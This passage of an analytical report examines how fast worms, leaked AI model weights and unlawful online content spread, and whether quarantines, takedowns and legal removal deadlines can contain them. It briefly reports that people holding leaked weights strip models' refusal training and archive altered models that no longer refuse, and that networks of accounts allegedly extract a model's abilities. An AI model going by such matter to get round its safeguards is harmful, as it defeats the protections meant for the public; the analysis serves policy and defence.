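| Outbreak | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Limit for isolating cases singly | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 28 seconds | 12 seconds | Many sites had filters within an hour |
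| WannaCry, 2017 | 18–25 minutes | 60–83 minutes | 26–36 minutes | Switch after 5–7 hours |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | 26 minutes | 85 minutes | 37 minutes | First removals after 64 minutes |
| Code Red, 2001 | 23–37 minutes | 77–123 minutes | 33–53 minutes | Manual blocks on individual networks |

The third column shows how long a team has to decide and act if it receives an alarm at a tenth of its limit and its measure stops all spread at once. In three of the four outbreaks that is an hour or more, enough for a prepared team with authority to act. Isolating machines one by one is harder, because the team has to find and isolate each one within about half an hour to an hour of its infection, day and night, while the number of infected machines keeps growing. People can't keep that up for long, so in practice this kind of isolation has to be automatic, as does every measure against a worm as fast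 as Slammer.

Automatic isolation will sometimes hit healthy machines, which makes owners reluctant to use it. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, suggest making each isolation short. A program cuts off any machine that behaves suspiciously and reconnects it after a fixed time T, even if nobody has inspected it. If the program takes an average time d to catch an active infected machine, that machine spends a share

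p = T/(T + d)

of its time in quarantine. With a detection time of five minutes and a quarantine of 20, p is 80%. A healthy machine that raises a false alarm once a day loses only 1.4% of its time.

In the simulated Code Red outbreak, this would cut the growth rate to about a fifth. The doubling time would rise from 14 minutes to 70, and the average time to reach 1% would rise from 2 hours 43 minutes to almost 14 hours, giving people most of a day to find a lasting solution. The formula assumes that the number of infected machines changes little during one quarantine, which is roughly true here but would not be for Slammer.

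*A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, by Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, combines an automatic limit on connections with a slower, better-informed decision to filter traffic. Each network limits how many outside machines its computers may contact in a given time. Networks also warn each other, and a network starts filtering only after several warnings, so one false alarm isn't enough. The limit gives the warnings time to arrive. In simulations with 1,000 machines, the combination slowed infections substantially more than either method alone. However, a slow worm could stay below the limit. Conficker, at eight attempts a minute, might go unnoticed in a network that allows ten.

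Customers can gain time against infected packages without having to detect them. If a company's systems wait a day before installing any new release, an infected version that npm removes after 100 minutes never reaches them. Security companies scan new releases within minutes, so they can find a worm even if nobody has installed it. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, and it doesn't protect a programmer who opens the infected source code directly.

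An automatic check also needs a signal the attacker can't produce. The first ChainDrop releases carried valid digital certificates showing which system had built them, because the attacker had used the project's own release system. Any tool that approved releases based on those certificates would have let the worm through.

Some steps are dangerous to automate. Security teams usually cancel stolen credentials first, but Marinho warns that ChainDrop checked every minute whether a stolen credential still worked, and that when it stopped working, the worm ran a further command, which the attacker could choose at any time. Disconnecting the machine from the network didn't trigger this command. Marinho therefore advises owners to disconnect the machine, save the evidence, remove the worm and only then cancel the credentials. Until then, any credentials the attacker already has keep working, so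 the worm can keep publishing in the owner's name. A program can safely disconnect the machine within seconds, but someone who understands the particular worm has to decide how soon to cancel the credentials.

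## Can leaked model weights be contained?

The spread of leaked model weights has no natural end point, unlike that of a worm, which runs out of machines to infect, or a post, which runs out of readers. A single person with a complete copy can use it for years or share it at any time, even if most people ignore it, and the company that trained the model can't switch that copy off.

An owner has two chances to contain a leak. The first is to stop a full copy from leaving their systems. If that fails, they may still be able to reach whoever has the copy before that person shares it.

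### How long it takes to copy a model

A byte is eight bits, so a file of S gigabytes takes

t = 8S/r

seconds to transfer at r gigabits a second. For 200 gigabytes, that is about 27 minutes at 1 gigabit a second and 4.4 hours at 100 megabits. The table applies the formula to other sizes, including LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta, the parent company of Facebook, introduced in 2023.

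| Files | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA model | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Largest LLaMA model, compressed to a quarter | 33 GB | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| All four LLaMA models | 235 GB | 31 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| A model with a trillion weights | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |

Only LLaMA's size, 235 gigabytes, was measured. The other sizes assume two bytes per weight before compression, which is consistent with LLaMA's size and its 118 billion weights. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, downloaded all four LLaMA models to a server in Chicago in 98 minutes, at about 320 megabits a second.

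The owner has the full transfer time to respond only if the alarm goes off as the copying starts. If it goes off ten minutes into a 27-minute transfer, staff have 17 minutes to cut the connection. Even an interrupted transfer can do damage, because someone who downloads the four LLaMA models from smallest to largest has three of them once 45% of the data has arrived.

Owners can lengthen these times beforehand by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A cap of 10 megabits a second would stretch the time to copy the trillion-weight model to 18 days. But a cap does not help once the owner has given copies to outsiders. Suppose 1,000 approved people hold the weights, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of sharing them each day. The formula for random copying, with k at 0.1 a day, then gives about a 50% chance that at least one of them shares the weights within a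 week.

### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered copies of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, a link to the whole set of models appeared on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link was a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so closing one server doesn't stop the downloads.

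Presser began downloading the torrent but found that it would take more than 16 hours. The files included a working link to Meta's server, and he told his followers about it. The times for that night come from an interview with The Verge, which Presser published in full under the username shawwn.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Since the torrent appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 March | Somebody posts the torrent on 4chan | – |
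| 4–5 March | Presser publicises the link to Meta's server | 1–2 days |
| Within 2 hours | Meta shuts the link | 1–2 days |
| 90 minutes later | Presser has a full copy online with another hosting company | 1–2 days |
| 9 March | Compressed versions can run on home graphics cards | 6 days |
| 20 March | Meta sends a takedown notice to the code-sharing site GitHub | 17 days |
| 21 March | GitHub publishes the notice, having acted against 403 repositories | 18 days |

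Meta shut the link quickly, but the faster download was offline for only an hour and a half, and the torrent was available throughout. The shutdown led Presser to make a copy that Meta didn't control. His tweet about it drew more than 140,000 views, though it might have done so anyway.

Meta's (2023) takedown notice named only Presser's repository but alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed, so GitHub removed the whole network of 403 repositories. By Presser's own description, however, the repository held a short program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. The takedown removed hundreds of copies of this program, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights still had them.

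As a rough estimate, if everyone with a copy of LLaMA sent it in full to one new person at 100 megabits a second, the number of copies would double every 5.2 hours, and a thousand people could have the model after about 52 hours. Torrents can be faster, because people pass on pieces before they have the whole file. By the time of the notice, 17 days after the leak, the number of copies probably depended only on how many people wanted one.

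There is no reliable count of those copies. Presser guessed that thousands of people had downloaded the models. The measured quantities are the size of the files, some transfer speeds and the number of repositories that GitHub removed.

Altered versions appeared almost immediately. Presser first wrote that few people could try the largest model because they lacked the eight specialised graphics cards it needed. On 5 March he quoted a user who had compressed it to run on a single card, rented for $1.50 an hour. By 9 March, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) included instructions for cards with as little as 6 gigabytes of memory and new torrents for the compressed files. Compression also defeats digital fingerprints, as editing did for the Christchurch video.

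Meta didn't deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between "responsibility and openness". In a June letter, members of the US Senate (2023) asked Meta what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its practices given the model's "unrestrained availability". More than three years later, the timeline in Lambert's (2026) Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, still linked to a copy of the largest LLaMA model under a non-Meta account.

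### Miqu, NovelAI and leaked source code

In January 2024, a user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and somebody linked to it on 4chan the same day, The Decoder reported. A few days later, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat. By then an uncompressed version was also circulating, Slashdot noted. Mistral would have had to act on the first day to contain the leak, and its later confirmation mainly told people that the file was genuine.

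The 2022 leak from NovelAI, which sells AI-written stories and AI-generated images, is much less well documented, and most of the records are takedown requests. The company complained to Google on 12 November 2022, according to a Hugging Face user, ryuuusyutumodelleaked, in *商用利用不可能 no commercial use?*. GitHub's records show another notice on 30 November (GitHub, 2022). Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted the owners of the affected repositories so that they could make changes. This is fair to people who are wrongly accused, but it also gives everyone else more time to copy the files.

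The best-documented leaks of 2025 and 2026 involved AI companies' source code, which is much smaller than model weights. In March 2026, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). At 40 characters a line, that is 20 megabytes, which downloads at 100 megabits a second in less than two seconds, faster than anyone could respond. The Decoder counted more than 8,000 copies on GitHub despite mass takedowns. The model itself stayed on Anthropic's servers.

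Ending a break-in doesn't contain a stolen file, because the thief can keep a copy. The music generator Suno discovered a break-in in November 2025 and later said that it had been "quickly contained", according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. Suno may have shut the hacker out within hours, but the hacker still had a copy of the code eight months later, when it became news. The OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) recorded that July that the code showed how Suno had collected millions of songs for training.

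### What a company can do after a leak

Large hosting sites can remove a file quickly once they know about it, but people may have downloaded it by then. In November 2026, a researcher found five model files on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times before the site disabled them, and one copy was still available through another service (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). A leaked model would go through the same process, although these five weren't leaked. If the average file had taken a year to collect its 486 downloads, the random-copying formula implies that the site would have had to remove it within 55 minutes to keep the risk of a first copy to 5%. Two of the files had been online for less than a week, so the real limit was probably much shorter.

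Hosting sites also don't remove everything that worries security experts. In the same month, Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Some people prepare for removals in advance. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that shares models by torrent so that they outlast the sites that host them. At the end of November, it listed 33 models, 23 of them altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The originals were all still on Hugging Face, so members had saved their copies before anyone tried to take the models down. A torrent works only while somebody is sharing the file, so Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* overstates when it promises links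 "that can never be taken down". LibreAGI gives members four times the normal credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains, which suggests that unpopular files do disappear.

Legal notices work on companies that can be located and have something to lose, but the effect may be temporary. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores disputed content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. A notice has no practical effect on an anonymous person who has the file on a disk at home.

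Limiting access to computing power is another possibility, for example by requiring cloud companies to check who rents their hardware. This might stop somebody from running thousands of copies of a leaked model at once, but not from running one. The hardware needed for one copy can shrink quickly, as when the largest LLaMA model went from needing eight cards to needing one within about a day. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory, or at least seven cards of the same kind, which would cost roughly $10 an hour to rent at the 2023 price. The UK's AI Security Institute also found low costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, and $1.19 with another.

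Unlike the other measures, warning likely targets doesn't depend on finding the copies. A company that suspects the theft of a model with strong hacking skills can tell software makers and hospitals what the model can do, and perhaps give them access to it so they can find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Fixes take time, typically about 100 days in the Zero Day Initiative's records, so it makes sense to send warnings at the first good evidence of theft, without waiting to see whether the weights appear in public.

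### Does slowing access still help?

Let L be the time until an equally capable model is freely available anyway. Suppose takedowns cause a share c of would-be misusers to give up and delay the others by d. The average time without access that takedowns add per person is

cL + (1 − c)d.

If L is 120 days and takedowns only cause a week's delay, they remove 7 days, or 6%. If 30% of people also give up, takedowns remove an average of 41 days, or 34%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from people who give up. Preventing the leak would remove all 120 days.

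No one seems to have measured c for a model leak. Presser found a 16-hour download too slow and looked for another way, which shows that obstacles matter. But one skilled person removed that obstacle for everybody else in an evening, and others soon did the same for the hardware requirements. Presser wrote at the time that "determined hackers" could get the model regardless.

Whether takedowns are worthwhile depends on the kind of harm. For fake nude images or routine fraud, the total harm depends on how many people can easily use the model, so an obstacle that deters a third of them is valuable. If a few capable attackers could cause most of the harm, the average deterrence rate is misleading, because they are the least likely to give up. Against them, takedowns provide only the delay, d in the formula, and a week or two is useful mainly if defenders use it to prepare.

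### How long containment would be worth anything

Containment loses its value once people can legally download an equally capable model. For LLaMA, this took about four months. Lambert's timeline lists its successor, Llama 2, as an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from July 2023. Even if Meta had prevented the leak, it would have kept that level of ability from the public only until it released Llama 2.

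The best current estimates of this period come from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The lag is therefore shortest on the day a better open model is released, and it grows until the next one comes out.

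Other researchers find longer lags. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of the tasks models can complete. To measure hacking skills alone, AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a special version of Epoch AI's index. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

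| Source | Basis | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index, Amazon Ergo on release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tests, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
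| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Estimates of closed models' lead over open ones range from two to ten months, but four to seven months is probably the most relevant figure for a model whose main danger is hacking. AISI measured a lead of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lead seems to be getting shorter. It is counted from the closed model's release, so if someone steals the model three months later, only one to four months remain. For a model that its developer hasn't released yet, the lead is longer than any of these figures, because they compare only public models.

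Two models with equal test scores may not be equally dangerous. The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers train for them. Past lags also don't reliably predict future ones. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with two closed models, and cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will follow as quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The lead of closed models could also shrink without a leak. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract abilities from its Claude models through ordinary conversations. If so, they did this without the weights leaving Anthropic's servers.

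### Models that nobody can recall

A developer who deliberately publishes weights can't recall them either, and AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use or ban users. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people with the weights can often undo that training easily. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it hosted the model.

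When a developer releases weights deliberately, it chooses the date, so unlike in a leak, it can take containment measures first. For example, it can leave hazardous material out of the training data. The model then can't reveal that material when somebody strips out its safeguards, although a skilled user might train the missing knowledge back in. The developer could also give defenders early access and delay the release until they have fixed the flaws the model finds.

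People disagree about whether some abilities should be released at all. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models also help defenders, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a 2026 break-in. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster, and notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. AISI's figures partly support both views. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a head start of several months, but it helps only those who can repair their systems in that time.

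## Were the legal deadlines for removing content based on evidence of spread?

A website can take down a post or video within minutes of a request, but no court can recall a model that strangers have copied. Lawmakers have set deadlines for removing posts and videos after notice.

| Law | Limit | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | 1 hour | The host receives an authority's removal order |
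| India's IT Rules, for nudity and impersonation | 2 hours | A user complains |
| India's IT Rules, for other unlawful content | 3 hours | The platform receives a government or court order |
| Australia's Online Safety Act, for intimate images | 24 hours | The provider receives the regulator's notice |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, for intimate images | 48 hours | The platform receives a valid request |
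| Germany's Network Enforcement Act, until 2024 | 24 hours if clearly unlawful, otherwise usually 7 days | The platform receives a complaint |
| UK Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023 | "Swiftly" | The provider learns of the content |
| EU Digital Services Act | "Expeditiously" | The host learns of the content |

None of these clocks starts when the content appears, so every one of these laws leaves detection time open.

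### Where the EU's one hour came from

The EU's one-hour limit is the shortest in the table, and its preparatory documents cite a measurement of spread. The regulation lets national authorities order a host to remove terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), traces the one-hour limit to a recital in the law about the "speed at which terrorist content is disseminated across online services".

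The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied the draft law, gives figures for how fast propaganda from Islamic State (Daesh) spread. A third of all links to a new item were shared within one hour of its release, and three quarters within four hours. The first figure comes from a UK Home Office press release, and the second from a UK government analysis of June 2018.

The Home Office press release, *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, mainly announced a tool for detecting Daesh videos. It also states that most links go out within two hours, and attributes the figures to unnamed "previous research". It doesn't specify how many links the researchers counted, on which platforms or in which months.

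| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2017 | The UK prime minister, Theresa May, asks companies to remove terrorist content within one to two hours |
| 13 February 2018 | The Home Office publishes the one-hour figure |
| 1 March 2018 | The Commission recommends removal within an hour of referral |
| June 2018 | The UK analysis gives the four-hour figure |
| 12 September 2018 | The Commission proposes a binding hour, counted from an order |
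| 7 June 2022 | The regulation starts to apply |

The Commission had therefore chosen one hour about three months before the date of the analysis that supplied the four-hour figure. The one-hour figure was published 16 days before the recommendation, although officials may have seen the underlying research earlier. The dates suggest that the political demand for one to two hours came first and that the Commission added at least part of the evidence afterwards.

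The impact assessment compares three versions of the law that differ in how widely they define terrorist content and how much automatic detection they require. All three contain the same one-hour limit, so comparing them can't show how much more spread that limit would prevent than a limit of four hours or a day. The Commission expected the one-hour limit to be among the main costs for companies under every version. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours a week, and nearly half of Europe's small and medium-sized hosts are micro-enterprises.

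### What the link figures can support

The three published figures fit a simple curve quite well. If a third of the remaining links go out in each hour, the share still to come after t hours is

(2/3)^t.

By this formula, 56% of links have been shared after two hours, which agrees with the Home Office's "majority". After four hours the share is 80%, slightly more than the reported three quarters. The half-life is 1.7 hours (about 100 minutes), fairly close to the 80 minutes that Pfeffer and colleagues measured for views of ordinary tweets. The figures are therefore plausible, although they are poorly documented.

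However, they measure time from release, while the one-hour legal deadline starts with a removal order. The next table uses the formula to compare a host that takes one hour with one that takes four.

| Order reaches the host | Links already out | Still to come if the host takes 1 hour | Still to come if the host takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0% | 67% | 20% |
| After 1 hour | 33% | 44% | 13% |
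| After 3 hours | 70% | 20% | 6% |
| After 12 hours | 99% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

If an order arrives three hours after release and the host uses its full hour, about three quarters of the links are already out by the time the content comes down, according to the government's own figures. The one-hour limit makes a large difference if the order comes at once, since 47 percentage points more of the links are still to come at the deadline than with a four-hour limit. If the order comes after 12 hours, the difference is less than half a percentage point.

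An authority that has never sent a particular host a removal order must tell it about the procedures and deadlines at least 12 hours before sending the first one. The regulation waives this wait in justified emergencies. Otherwise, a first order can't require removal until 13 hours after the authority first makes contact. The wait is fair to small companies, but it removes nearly all the benefit expected from the link figures, and terrorist groups increasingly use small companies. By 2018, 68% of the notices that Europol, the EU's police agency, sent to hosts went to micro, small or unregistered companies, up from 7% in 2015.

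A count of links is also a poor substitute for a count of views. When a host deletes a file, every link to that copy stops working, including links posted in the first hour. Late removal therefore achieves much more than the table implies if people keep clicking on a link for days after it appears, and less if they click at once. Many hosts could find out when people click from their own server logs, which record when a file is opened.

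The regulation sets the same time limit for sites with very different audiences. More than half of the companies that Europol had identified as hosting terrorist content offered file storage, and most of these reached few people, with a median of 20,000 views a month, or about 28 an hour across the whole site. The largest platforms have hundreds of millions of views a month, so an hour's delay there can expose far more people.

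The figures also describe a single organisation while it was planning its releases carefully. The European Commission notes that supporters often set up accounts in advance so that a new item would spread quickly. The early burst of links therefore resulted partly from this preparation, and there is no reason to expect the same curve for a lone attacker's manifesto or a fake video that strangers pass on. Experts from authorities, companies and civil society all told FRA that footage of attacks such as the one in Christchurch needs fast removal, but some doubted that the other content covered by the regulation is equally urgent.

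### The golden window and the *Rumiyah* study

May told the United Nations that Daesh propaganda stayed online for an average of 36 hours. She wanted to cut this to one to two hours, a range that became known as the "golden window". The idea is that removal within this time prevents the material from spreading. By the Home Office's figures, however, a third of the links are already out after one hour and most are out after two, so removal within the window can reduce spread but can't prevent it.

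*Who disseminates Rumiyah?* (Grinnell, Macdonald and colleagues, April 2018) is the best available study of how such material circulated. It covers tweets about nine issues of *Rumiyah*, an online magazine published by Daesh, posted by 9,968 users with English-language settings within 21 days of an issue's release. It focuses on 1,409 users who wrote their own tweet with a link to another site, rather than retweeting someone else's.

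By the end of the study, Twitter had suspended 71% of these users, and nearly all of those suspended sympathised with Daesh. Half of the suspended accounts had been less than a day old when they posted, and more than half had no followers. Nine in ten of their first posts got no retweets, 99% got four or fewer, and the most shared got ten. The average can't have been much above 0.5 retweets per post, so sharing on Twitter alone would have died out quickly.

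Grinnell and colleagues conclude that the sympathisers made only a "small splash". The accounts seemed to rely on people searching for the magazine by name, and many posted repeatedly to make it easier to find. Another account posted 9,547 tweets containing the magazine's hashtag and random characters. Whoever ran this account made real copies harder to find without anyone removing them.

The study doesn't test the golden window, because the researchers recorded whether Twitter had suspended an account by the end of October 2017 but not when. The posts may have drawn few retweets because Twitter acted quickly, which would support a short deadline. Or the accounts may have had no audience, in which case another hour online would have made little difference. The large share of accounts without followers suggests the second explanation, but separating the two would require suspension times.

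In the study, the users whose accounts survived reached a wider audience than the sympathisers. They had more followers, and one of their posts drew 220 retweets. They were mostly private individuals, analysts and news organisations, and most of their posts were critical or factual. In an earlier pilot study, a single issue of *Dabiq*, the magazine that preceded *Rumiyah*, attracted 11,586 users, more than the nine issues of *Rumiyah* together. Most of the users who posted their own links to it or to discussion of it still had their accounts afterwards. The EU regulation protects journalism, research and material that raises awareness of terrorism, so a faster deadline wouldn't and shouldn't stop this kind of attention.

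The links also show that removal depends on several companies. Suspended users posted 946 links to the 11 sites they used most. A quarter went to Google Drive, a fifth to the Internet Archive, and 81% to the top five sites combined. Two Russian services, Mail.ru and Yandex, accounted for 15%. Even if Google had removed every copy it hosted within a minute, three quarters of these links would still have worked. The European Commission's assessment mentions one partial solution, a database of digital fingerprints that 13 companies used in 2018 to block files another member had already removed.

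In a footnote, Grinnell and colleagues point out that May's one to two hours began when content was posted, while the Commission's one hour began when an authority referred it to the company.

### The hours before an order

The European Commission wrote in its 2018 impact assessment that police units looking for terrorist content might need hours or days to find an item. Some companies with automatic detection claimed to find items within minutes.

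Eight years later, the Dutch experience is much the same. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a report for the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, finds that the main difficulty comes before an order is issued. Staff at the Dutch authority search for content by hand. They then assess it against the legal definition, normally with more than one reviewer, and ask the police whether removal would interfere with an investigation. The authority estimates that about three quarters of flagged content never leads to an order. Either the material doesn't clearly meet the definition, or it disappears before the authority can act.

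WODC recommends automatic detection partly so that the authority can find content outside office hours. If an authority works from nine to five on weekdays, its office is closed for 128 of the week's 168 hours, and content that appears at a random moment waits 15 hours on average before anyone is at work to look for it. Terrorist groups don't release material at random, though. Going by the first tweets that Grinnell and colleagues collected, five of the nine *Rumiyah* issues appeared after five in the afternoon or at a weekend.

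Experts told FRA that authorities sometimes gather several items and send the orders all at once. This adds to the delay and leaves the host one hour to deal with the whole batch. If an authority did this once a week, an item found at a random time would wait three and a half days on average, and the one-hour deadline would be about 1% of the time between discovery and removal. An authority that can wait several days to send an order is, in effect, treating the content as not urgent.

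Most of the delay seems to come before hosts are notified, as on the large platforms that Truong and colleagues studied. Faster work by the authorities would therefore help far more than a shorter deadline for hosts.

### How well companies comply with removal orders

| Orders | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six EU countries, to the end of 2023 | At least 349 | Ten missed the hour |
| Netherlands, 2024 and 2025 | About 330 | Almost all met the hour |
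| Ireland, 2025 | 1 | The host removed the content |
| Experts from authorities in several countries | – | Nearly 90% of orders ended in removal |

The first row comes from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024), the second from WODC and the last from FRA. The Irish case is from the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. Ten removals in the first row were late, all by the same host, so 97% of orders met the limit. The lower figure of nearly 90% probably includes orders that hosts never carried out. WODC reports that companies without an office or representative in Europe are hard to reach.

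Companies appear to have become faster. In 2018, most of those reporting to the Commission failed to remove content within an hour of a referral, a request they may refuse. Some had improved sharply even before the law, one of them from 0% to 66% removed within the hour. Referrals and binding orders aren't exactly comparable, because authorities choose clearer cases for orders. But the change is large enough to suggest that a deadline backed by fines shortens the action stage.

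Even when a host complies with a removal order, the official response time can leave out much of the real delay. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, the German police first sent hosts referrals about some of the related material and issued removal orders only when the hosts didn't act on them. If the police referred an item a day before ordering its removal, and the host removed it an hour after the order, the official response time would be one hour, although the host had known about the item for 25 hours.

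The authorities themselves don't always insist on the hour. Some told FRA that they would accept up to 24 hours, and in a few cases hosts had taken a couple of days. Such leniency is hard to reconcile with a rule based on links that mostly go out within two hours. It makes more sense if much of the content in the orders is old or spreads slowly. (France's Constitutional Council had already struck down a similar one-hour duty in national law in 2020.)

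Orders account for a tiny share of removals. The Dutch authority issued about 20% of the EU's orders in 2024 and 2025, which implies a total of roughly 1,650, or between two and three a day. Facebook alone acted on 1.9 million pieces of Daesh and al-Qaeda content in the first three months of 2018. Authorities also rely far more on referrals, for which the regulation sets no deadline. Europol's system handled at least 14,615 referrals in the second half of 2023, more than forty times the number of orders issued in the regulation's first year and a half. The regulation's largest effect may be indirect, because the European Commission says hosts have responded better to referrals since it came into force.

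Nobody knows whether any of this has reduced the spread of terrorist content. The Commission concluded in 2024 that the regulation had helped to limit spread, but the figures in its report are mainly counts of orders and response times. WODC finds that individual orders work, but says the law's wider effect can't be calculated because nobody measured the amount of terrorist content beforehand. Material also moves to other platforms and to private channels. In February 2026, the Commission announced that it would complete its own evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026). That evaluation will also lack a baseline from before the law.

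### The 48-hour limit in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person in them. That person, or a representative, sends the platform a signed request with enough information to locate the image. The platform must then remove it as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). This legal summary gives no reason for choosing 48 hours over 24 or 72.

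Measurements of spread would have led to different deadlines for different platforms. On X, only about 2% of reposts came after a post's first two days online, judging by the Community Notes data of Slaughter and colleagues. If X took the full 48 hours to remove a post, it would prevent very little resharing, even if the victim complained at once. For YouTube, Graffius gives a half-life of about 10.6 days. If reactions faded exponentially, only an eighth of them would have come within the first 48 hours.

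An intimate image can harm the person in it for as long as anyone can find it, so removing it has value long after most of the sharing has stopped. Slowing the resharing may therefore not be the main purpose of requiring removal. The duty to look for identical copies also makes the image harder to find, but it doesn't cover altered copies.

The Act's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. Its criminal provisions name both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions name only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service says a court could therefore read the duty as excluding deepfakes. It also sets out the opposite reading, which the Act's definitions support by describing a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The law firm McNees reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC),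 which enforces the duty, applies the 48-hour deadline to both real and AI-generated images.

Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Shortly before, the FTC sent warning letters to at least 15 companies. It also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore their requests. These steps suggest the agency takes the law seriously, but they don't show how often platforms meet the deadline.

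Platforms could provide better figures. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that they number each request and send the victim status updates. Those records would show the time from request to removal. Platforms also know when each image was posted, so they could publish the full time from posting to removal with almost no extra work. Lawmakers could then see how much of the delay comes before the request.

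### India's cut from 36 hours to three

India changed its rules on 10 February 2026, and platforms had to comply from 20 February, whereas the US law gave them a year to prepare. The new rules expressly cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to GALA's *India's 2026 IT Rules Amendment*. Platforms have three hours to remove content after receiving a government or court order, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). They have two hours for complaints about nudity or impersonation.

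In August, a minister told parliament that the time limit for orders had fallen from 36 hours to three, and the limit for sensitive complaints from 24 hours to two, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*. The official statement refers to the threat from deepfakes.

Both limits fell by a factor of exactly 12. That would be a strange coincidence if officials had based each limit on how fast that kind of content spreads. It looks more like a general decision to make platforms act much faster. This is only weak evidence, though, because officials can also round a measured result to a convenient figure.

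The shorter limits can still reduce resharing, whatever they were based on. Suppose somebody complains about a fake nude image on X 12 hours after it appears, and the platform uses all the time the law allows. Under the old 24-hour limit, the image comes down 36 hours after it appeared, with about 11% of the reposts still to come, while the new 2-hour limit brings it down after 14 hours, with about 28% still to come. If the complaint arrives only after two days, both figures are around 2% or lower, and the change makes almost no difference to resharing.

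The two-hour limit has an advantage over the three-hour one because it starts with the victim's complaint, without an order from an official or a judge. For other unlawful content, the three hours start only after the government or a court issues an order, and the deadline for platforms doesn't limit how long that takes.

### Germany's two limits and the 24 hours in EU law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove clearly unlawful content and usually seven days to remove other unlawful content. The deadline depended on how hard the content was to judge. A network had 24 hours to remove a crude threat that hardly anyone had seen, but could have a week to remove a carefully worded lie about a politician, even if it was spreading to millions of people.

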